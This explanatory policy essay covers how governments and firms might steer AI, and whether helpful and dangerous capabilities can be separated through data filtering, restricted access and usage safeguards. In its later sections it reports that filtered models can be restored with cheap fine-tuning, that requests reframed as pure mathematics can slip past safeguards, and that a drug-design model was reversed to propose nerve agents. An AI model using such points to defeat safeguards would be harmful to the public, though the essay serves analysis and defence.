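Governments have gentler ways to influence technology than banning it, such as funding research, taxing some things more than others and buying a lot of software. Supporters of redirection want governments to use these methods to steer AI, and several of the best-known also want to limit its power. Supporters disagree about where to steer it. Some want more protection against dangerous technologies, while others want more help for workers, AI developed as narrow tools, or more compute devoted to serving people.

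### Four versions of redirection

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. His *Superintelligence* (2014) later suggested that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. If he is right, we can choose only the order in which technologies arrive, not which ones we end up with. The order matters because if someone engineers a dangerous virus, a country that can already make vaccines within weeks will do much better than one that learns how afterwards. Bostrom's advice is partly a form of restraint, since it includes slowing dangerous technologies.

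In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as those for cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He called this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wanted tools that protect people without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. But he doubted that this would always be enough, and in a 2025 follow-up he suggested that governments should also be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

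Zuckerberg makes a related proposal in his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. AI companies would give the government partly trained copies of new models, along with engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before the finished models were released to the public. The head start would matter because defenders have to fix every important system, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

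The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with workers. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they distinguish automation, where machines take over people's tasks, from technology that gives people new tasks or makes them better at their work. A robot that replaces warehouse packers is automation. In *Will we squander the AI opportunity?* (Oman Observer, 2025), Acemoglu's examples of the second kind are giving electricians the knowledge to handle new equipment and nurses the knowledge to make more of the important decisions. He argues in Prospect that in periods when technology created new tasks, productivity grew faster and wages were more likely to rise.

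In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns against the pursuit of human-like machines. The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and as many clay pots and horse-drawn carts as they liked, but they would still have been poor by our standards, because most progress since then has come from doing new things. He calls the pursuit of human-like machines a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and might then be unable to claim a share of the new wealth or change the arrangement later.

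Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants to steer developers toward what he calls "tool AI". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would stop companies from building systems with high levels of all three, but let them build powerful systems that lack at least one. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is excellent at predicting the shapes of proteins but can't do much else. A driverless car is autonomous but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a contract.

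Zuckerberg and Thayer favour moving compute from building better AI to serving people with existing AI. This form of redirection is the easiest to express as a number, but the least specific about what people get.

These aims can conflict. A general agent that searches a company's network for security flaws and repairs them would suit Buterin but worry Aguirre. A narrow program that reads X-rays without a radiologist would suit Aguirre, but Acemoglu might object if it replaced radiologists without doing the job much better. Chatbots that kept users scrolling could meet a target for serving people without meeting everyone else's criteria.

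### Whether markets choose the wrong direction

The general argument for redirecting AI is that people choose the direction of technology, markets often lead them to choose badly, and governments have tools that could improve those choices.

Developers do make such choices when they decide which data to collect, which tasks to reward a model for completing, and whether a product hands over a finished answer or helps a person work one out. But they have less control over the outcome as models become more general. A model that can help a lawyer draft a contract can probably draft one without the lawyer, so the law firm decides whether the AI assists the lawyer or replaces them. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) similarly argues that users of Aguirre's kind of tool gain speed and money by letting it act on its own advice, so someone will usually turn a good tool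 into an agent. Efforts to redirect AI therefore have to reach the people who use it as well as those who build it.

Taxes are the clearest reason to think that markets choose badly between labour and automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of roughly 25 to 34 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose a job takes $60,000 worth of a worker's time or $70,000 worth of software. If tax adds 30 percent to the first cost and 5 percent to the second, the employer pays $78,000 for the worker or $73,500 for the software, and so automates the job even though the worker could do it with fewer resources. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, because it displaces people without making the economy much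 more productive.

Acemoglu also blames market power. Large technology companies already know how to make money from automation and advertising, he writes, but have no obvious market for tools that complement workers. They also collect people's data without paying for it, which works like a subsidy. His other explanation is prestige and ideology, especially the belief that machines should surpass humans, which he considers elitist and essentially authoritarian. This explanation is hard to test and unfair to some researchers, who may want general AI because they expect it to cure diseases.

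Protective technologies have a simpler problem, because a company that prevents a pandemic can't charge the people it kept from falling ill. Even if no one has bad motives, the company will invest less in prevention than those people would have wanted. This makes the case for public funding stronger in Bostrom's and Buterin's versions than in the others.

The main reply is that automation also makes goods and services cheaper, which helps everyone who buys them. Zuckerberg adds that compute will always be limited, so people will use it to invent valuable things rather than automate existing jobs. He is right that limited compute forces people to choose between uses, but his prediction holds only if invention pays more per chip than automation. Employers can work out in advance what automation would save them in wages, whereas few inventors know what their inventions will earn.

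### What employment figures show so far

Zuckerberg says recent statistics, which he doesn't name, suggest people's abilities could grow at least as fast as automation. The best-known evidence on the other side is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied US payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and they found no such decline where people mostly used it to assist their own work.

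That last comparison comes closest to testing directly whether direction matters, and it supports Acemoglu and Johnson. It isn't conclusive, because the jobs that AI automates may differ from the others in ways that also affect hiring. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

Later figures are mixed. In August 2026 the same three economists reported that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they titled the paper *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young French people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no clear drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen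 in jobs with little exposure. An earlier Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An employer that stops recruiting juniors but keeps its existing staff will barely change total employment for a year or two, and the Danish data end before AI agents became common. But most of these studies measure exposure, which is whether AI could do much of a job, not whether employers bought AI that replaced people or AI that assisted them.

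A tool that assists workers can also reduce hiring. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most. Acemoglu would presumably approve of the tool. Yet if the number of customer problems stayed the same, the company would need about 13 percent fewer agents. Those jobs would survive only if better service brought in more business or the agents took on new work. A government that wants to protect workers therefore has to ask whether demand will grow or new tasks will appear, not just whether a product's maker calls it an assistant.

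### How governments can steer

One advantage of using taxes is that officials don't need to judge individual products. Cutting payroll taxes makes every worker cheaper relative to software, and a large enough cut would reverse the choice in the $60,000 example, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue. Raising taxes on software would bring in money but would also make the nurse's diagnostic tool more expensive, because a tax office can't easily tell software that replaces nurses from software that helps them.

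Acemoglu would also tax revenue from digital advertising but not from subscriptions. Companies would then have less reason to build AI that holds people's attention and more reason to build something worth paying for. But advertising pays for services used by people who couldn't afford a subscription. He also wants a market in which companies pay for data, so that experienced workers have a reason to record the expertise that specialised AI needs.

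Research grants let a government choose a subject directly, but critics say that governments choose badly. Officials know less than engineers about what will work, and they can find it hard to end a project when voters' jobs depend on it. Japan's Fifth Generation project is an early example from AI. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers using specialised parallel hardware and programming based on formal logic. Researchers learned a lot, but cheaper general-purpose machines improved so fast that few people wanted the specialised ones.

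But governments have also chosen well. The US Defense Department paid for Arpanet, the network that led to the internet, when no company had much reason to build it. Arpanet succeeded partly because researchers could use it for purposes nobody had planned. In 2020 the US government backed several Covid-19 vaccines that worked in different ways, knowing that some might fail. These examples suggest that public funding works better when it goes to infrastructure or several different approaches than when it goes to a single design.

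Prizes reward a result without choosing a design in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison built a sufficiently accurate timepiece, although many astronomers had expected the answer to come from observing the Moon. He then spent years fighting to be paid. A prize also needs a clear test for winning. Judges could tell whether a drug had halved deaths from pancreatic cancer, but they would disagree about whether an AI had made work more meaningful. And because prizes pay only at the end, inventors need other funding until then.

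Procurement is similar, except that the government promises to be a customer. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a market they would otherwise have lacked. An education ministry could promise to buy an AI tutor that raised pupils' results in exams taken without AI. The ministry would be paying for what pupils learned, and companies could decide how to build the tutor.

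A government can also set aside compute for public goals. This helps where researchers have good ideas and data but can't afford the chips, or can't wait months for a purchase to go through. It helps less when the delay is in recruiting patients for a drug trial.

### The Genesis Mission's first year

The US government is trying several of these methods together in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2026), which leads the mission, says it aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Doubling in that time would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that US research productivity had been falling by about 5 percent a year, so by their measure Genesis would have to reverse a long decline.

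GovConWire describes the early funding, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers the July expansion to more than 15 agencies. The main commitments are large, but adding them together could overstate the total because some announcements may count the same money twice.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories |
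| March 2026 | $293 million call for research proposals |
| June 2026 | $1 billion partnership with Japan |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion from federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute from 11 companies |

Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the $2.4 billion total, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Meta is not among the 11 donors. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the companies are giving credits and tools rather than cash, and that the White House hasn't said how it calculated their value or when scientists will receive them. A company can value credits at list price even if the chips would otherwise have sat idle, so the cost to the donors may be much less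 than $2.4 billion.

The mission's goals include finding treatments for childhood cancers, new uses for existing drugs and earlier warnings of disease for veterans. The mission also covers electricity grids, the detection of biological threats, and faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If both sums are part of the $5 billion, defence accounts for about 30 percent of it. People who support redirecting AI because they want cures might not expect it to include weapons work.

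The first tangible demonstration was military. In May, government laboratories twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah. The vehicle measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target (Aerospace Testing International). The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, says it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Its engineers used 3D printing as well as AI, so not all of the savings came from AI.

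On the civilian side, Genesis has mostly produced infrastructure and a large set of new projects. In July the Energy Department showed a recorded demonstration of a platform that lets researchers choose an AI model and start work without waiting for procurement, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. In November Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, opened to scientists. AMD, which supplies the chips, says Lux's first Genesis projects include fusion power, new materials and river forecasting. By then the mission had 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, and October's 12 larger awards alone were worth $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the projects are only months old, so it is too early to expect cures.

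Nobody can be sure how much of the money is new. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the Energy Department "recolored" the $320 million it announced in December 2025 as Genesis funding, including $79 million for an existing scientific computing programme. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics also find the mission hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. If the critics are right, the government is moving scientists into AI work at least as much as it is applying AI to science.

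Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil says a lack of funding is limiting the mission's impact.

He also faces the problem of picking winners. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that large teams needed a private partner to apply for the $293 million, and that companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the first 278 awards. Company scientists may know best which problems are solvable, but they also have an interest in the answer. The projects cover all 50 states, which helps local laboratories and helps win votes in Congress, but scientific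 merit alone might not have produced that distribution.

Thayer would give Genesis a single goal, curing cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge the mission by any one goal, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A single goal would make failure obvious, which is useful to taxpayers. But cancer is many diseases, and even a drug discovered today might not finish its trials by 2029. Several narrower goals with dates, such as a proven treatment for one childhood cancer, would be easier to check, and the mission's success wouldn't depend on a single result.

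### Meta's pledge and a 75 percent floor

In a September post, Zuckerberg committed Meta to using the "significant majority" of its compute to serve people, according to Chris Thomas of Reuters. Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called racing toward recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest ways to lose control of powerful models.

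Zuckerberg hasn't defined "serving people" or said what percentage he means by "significant majority", which could be 60 percent or 95. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and a few weeks before the post it agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Compute used to make a feed harder to put down could count toward the pledge, even though many users would rather spend less time on it.

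The August essay makes a larger exception, saying that Meta and others should build enough compute to put enough of it into self-improvement "to remain competitive". How much that takes depends on what Meta's rivals do. If they race, Meta can race too and still keep its pledge, as long as it also buys enough chips for everyone else. Zuckerberg would say that Meta should keep up, because a self-improving system with no equal would be more dangerous than several that check each other. He may be right, but that is an argument for racing, and he recommends the pledge as an alternative to racing.

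Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that AI for everyone will never happen if a few companies monopolise the computing it runs on. She cites a report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, with Meta trying to catch up. A company that serves a billion people can still change the price, the terms or the model whenever it likes.

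Thayer's proposal in Townhall is more precise. In a second White House accord, each frontier developer would commit at least 75 percent of its compute to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans, and the embedded evaluators from the first accord would check compliance. The evaluators could probably count the chips, but they would find it harder to tell customers' inference from inference by the company's own research agents. A "business customer" might also be another AI developer automating its research. The 75 percent minimum doesn't favour cancer research over advertising, so a company could comply without doing any of the altruistic work that Thayer wants.

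Thayer's floor also would not stop a lab's research from growing with its total compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on research and 40 on customers, roughly the split in the estimate that Thayer cites. Under his floor, it would cut research to 25 units. If its total compute then grew 2.5-fold in a year, it could spend a quarter of its 250 units, or 62.5, on research, which is more than it spent before the rule.

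The time the rule buys is

delay = ln(old research share ÷ new research share) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)

If a lab's research share of compute falls from 60 to 25 percent while its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is about 11 and a half months. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be about 26 months. The AI Futures Project's limit of 5 percent for making AI more capable would delay the lab by about 2.7 years at the faster growth rate. In each case the lab stays behind its original schedule, but its research compute keeps growing as fast as before. Serving more customers might even speed up that growth, because their payments can buy more chips.

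Better algorithms would shorten the delay. Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same power supply. If a lab achieved that on its 25 research units before sharing the improvement with customers, its research would have the equivalent of 2,500 units, while customers would still have 75. People would then be directing three-quarters of the chips but only about 3 percent of the intelligence.

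A share rule therefore delays self-improvement but does not cap it. To hold research at 25 units while total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, Thayer's floor would have to rise from 75 percent to 90 percent after one year and 96 percent after two. Limiting the research units directly would be simpler, but that would be a form of restraint, and the companies would have to agree to a limit that didn't grow with their data centres.

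## Whether helpful and dangerous capabilities can be separated

Redirecting AI toward medicine makes people safer only if the abilities that medicine needs are mostly harmless. If developers can build AI that designs drugs but can't help anyone make a weapon, governments can fund drug design without restricting AI's capabilities. But if both tasks depend on the same ability, improving medical AI also makes it more dangerous. Supporters of restraint would then have the stronger case, unless someone found another way to contain the danger.

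A capability is dual-use when it serves both helpful and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ability that helps one person cure a disease and another create one. Amodei thinks AI is dual-use in general, because it captures the power of thought, which people have always used for both good and ill. But a dual-use ability doesn't always need to be banned. Pharmacists know how to poison people, and most countries deal with this by licensing pharmacists and locking up the drugs. AI developers need similar ways to vet users and restrict access to dangerous capabilities.

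### Training, access and use

Separation in training means the model never learns the dangerous ability. The developer has to know in advance which material teaches it, find that material among hundreds of millions of documents, and leave it out. This fails if the model can work out the missing knowledge from what remains, or if someone supplies it later.

Separation in access means that the model has the ability but only some people can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. It gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could repair important software first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but kept its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI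 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Companies that restrict access this way have to check who their users are and stop anyone from stealing the model. The approach also depends on no competitor releasing a similar model to everyone.

Separation in use means that the public can use the model but safeguards block harmful requests, even though the model can still answer them. When OpenAI turned off its biological filters for outside testers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model the testers had tried before on three of their four biology knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

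Dangerous requests are also hard to filter because they are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 100 million requests, the filter would let 10 dangerous ones through and block about 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would stop more attackers but also block more biologists. If an attacker and a biologist ask exactly the same question, the filter can't distinguish them from the text alone.

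In May, Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. It lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, so it separates helpful from dangerous capabilities by both who has access and what they use the models for.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

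The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this further training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps.

The filter did not help when the researchers gave a model a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such a passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without AI, so the model might not add much. They also suggest that a company could use this weakness by connecting the model to a restricted library only for trusted users.

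Filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine by removing individual words and phrases from the training data. They chose medicine as a stand-in because models this small can't learn much that is really dangerous. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

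The filtered models scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. The loss outside medicine was therefore small, but it would probably be larger for subjects that overlap more. For example, a scientist who designs vaccines needs to know much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

Another difficulty is that a company would have to train a separate model for each group of users. Roland and colleagues avoided this by building a model with removable modules. A small module reserved for virology learned from every virology paper in the training data, while the rest of the model learned from only some of them. Other modules covered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A company could turn the virology module off for the public and on for a vaccine laboratory.

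The method worked about as well as training five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the computation. An earlier form of the idea was much more wasteful, producing a model only about as good as a filtered one a fifth of the way through training, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). But Roland and colleagues' method still depends on knowing each document's subject. When half the training data had no labels, the model with its modules removed performed as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. Plain filtering was less effective, leaving a model that matched an ordinary one 85 percent of the way through. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible where two abilities overlap heavily.

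Filtering training data protects a company much better if it keeps its model on its own computers than if it publishes the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work only with proteins. The larger models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. Anyone who had the missing data could restore the lost ability with about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. That filter withstood 10,000 steps of further training, which is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it wouldn't stop anyone who had the right data and some technical skill.

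### From mathematics to codebreaking

Filtering can only work if a dangerous ability depends on particular knowledge. Codebreaking depends largely on mathematics that nobody would call dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the result. A mathematician who found one could use it to read other people's encrypted messages.

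On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed long before AI found them. The companies reported them to the US government and say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

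The announcement was not entirely a surprise, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two improved attacks found with Mythos Preview in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

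The companies were deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography, and outsiders can't tell how much training in the subject those models had. Still, filtering the training data probably couldn't have prevented the discoveries. Even without any papers on codebreaking, a model that can prove new theorems might work out the attacks. Removing the mathematics too would mean giving up one of the things AI does best.

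OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore relying on the other two kinds of separation. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A safeguard can block a request to attack a named cipher, but it may fail to block the same problem when someone presents it as pure mathematics.

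The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government systems, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in continuing, but they are right that nobody can fix a weakness without knowing about it. A supporter of restraint could reply that the weaknesses already existed and became urgent because AI became capable enough to find them.

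The remedy is "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that spies may already have copied encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Upgrading the encryption can't protect those copies.

### Finding flaws in software

Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw. Defenders often also write a working attack to prove that the flaw is serious. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, up from 78.5 percent for the company's previous best model at hacking. OpenAI says that Astra's ability to find unknown flaws can help defenders but also requires stronger safeguards. A training filter that removed this ability would deny it to both defenders and attackers.

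Defenders can still benefit more than attackers if they find the flaws first and fix them. By 18 November, people had added more than 100,000 flaws to the main public catalogue in 2026, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws before attackers do, accounts for only a small share of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* give these counts from Anthropic's public records:

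| Project Glasswing, by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic reported in total | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 7,349 |
| Listed findings, without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 |
| Of these, sent to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 flaws they had heard about. Checking takes time, and Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. Maintainers also have to deal with false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, looked into 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. But the table probably understates how useful Glasswing is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public records cover only open-source software and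 so omit anything partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Attackers have gained less from AI than many people feared. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, roughly the same rate as for all flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity thinks AI is helping defenders more for now. But attackers are getting faster. Among the flaws they exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

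Google's figures are more worrying. Exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 in six months, so the two clearly count different things, and only the trend within each set is informative. Google also found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine, against 26 percent of the rest. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems.

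Publishing a security flaw lets customers protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. An AI system discovered a flaw in a remote-access product, and a group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Customers who hadn't installed the fix by then were less safe than before anyone found the flaw.

### Designing proteins

Helpful and dangerous capabilities used to be partly separate in biology, because designing a protein took specialised models and the expertise to run them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could now design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. The company gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, and the model wrote code to generate the shapes of small proteins that might attach to them. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the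 laboratory, and 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eighteen of the successes were for one target, and only one was for another.

Specialised models did some of this work alongside the general model. SolubleMPNN proposed the sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape, and others helped choose which candidates to make. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 redesigns still worked.

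Some scientists suspect that protein-design models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. As evidence against this, OpenAI cites two sequences its model proposed for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. This makes simple copying less likely, but it is only one example.

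An AI-designed protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory still needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Someone who wanted to do harm would also need equipment, materials and practical skill, and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and orders. Governments can therefore still separate helpful from harmful work after the design stage. They have fewer chances to do this in cryptography and software, where an attacker may need only a computer.

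### What specialised systems give up

Helpful and dangerous capabilities are easiest to separate when a system can do only one job. The software in a driverless car turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking. It can kill someone in a crash, but making it a better driver doesn't make it better at hacking a bank. Improving a program that marks possible tumours on X-rays doesn't make it better at hacking either. Neither system has learned anything about computer security, and even if it had, it couldn't produce the code or instructions for a cyberattack.

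Specialised systems, such as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, can still be dangerous within their own fields. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described reversing a program that normally steered drug designs away from toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. Specialisation limits the range of harm a system can do, but doesn't always make that harm less severe.

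How much people lose by giving up general systems depends on the task. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives these results from OpenAI's computer tests:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% | 50% |
| Predicting a protein's whole structure (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 |

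OpenAI chose the tests, but it published one that its model failed badly. Specialised models are still far ahead at predicting whole structures, a task with plenty of data and a clear right answer. A country that allowed only specialised AI could keep that benefit, but this evidence suggests it would lose some ability to design new proteins.

Using specialised models instead of general ones would also reduce flexibility. A scientist can give a general model a different task by changing the instructions, while a specialised one may need new software or more training. There may be too little data on a rare disease to train a specialised model. Even medical diagnosis is no longer clearly a narrow task, since Microsoft built its diagnostic system around general language models.

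Aguirre's proposal to allow specialised tools but forbid powerful general agents would also take real enforcement. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol was already very good at running protein-design procedures and reproducing published biological AI tools. If general agents can use or rebuild the specialised tools, keeping the two apart requires restraining the agents.

### When steering is enough

Steering can replace limits when the useful work doesn't require the dangerous knowledge and the developer keeps control of the model. An AI tutor for schoolchildren doesn't need advanced virology, so its developer can filter the subject out without making the tutor much less useful. Steering can also be enough when causing harm requires a physical step, such as ordering DNA, that someone supervises well.

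When the helpful and harmful abilities are the same, as in software security and much of cryptography, steering can only give defenders a head start. That is enough if

time defenders need to fix the problem < time until attackers get the same ability

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that openly published models were usually 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones. A company that can repair its software in a few weeks could finish well within that time. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, which might be soon enough, but many other organisations will take longer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that some built-in security features may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners would have to replace the hardware. If defenders can't work any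 faster, slowing the spread or growth of AI's capabilities is the main remaining way to give them enough time.

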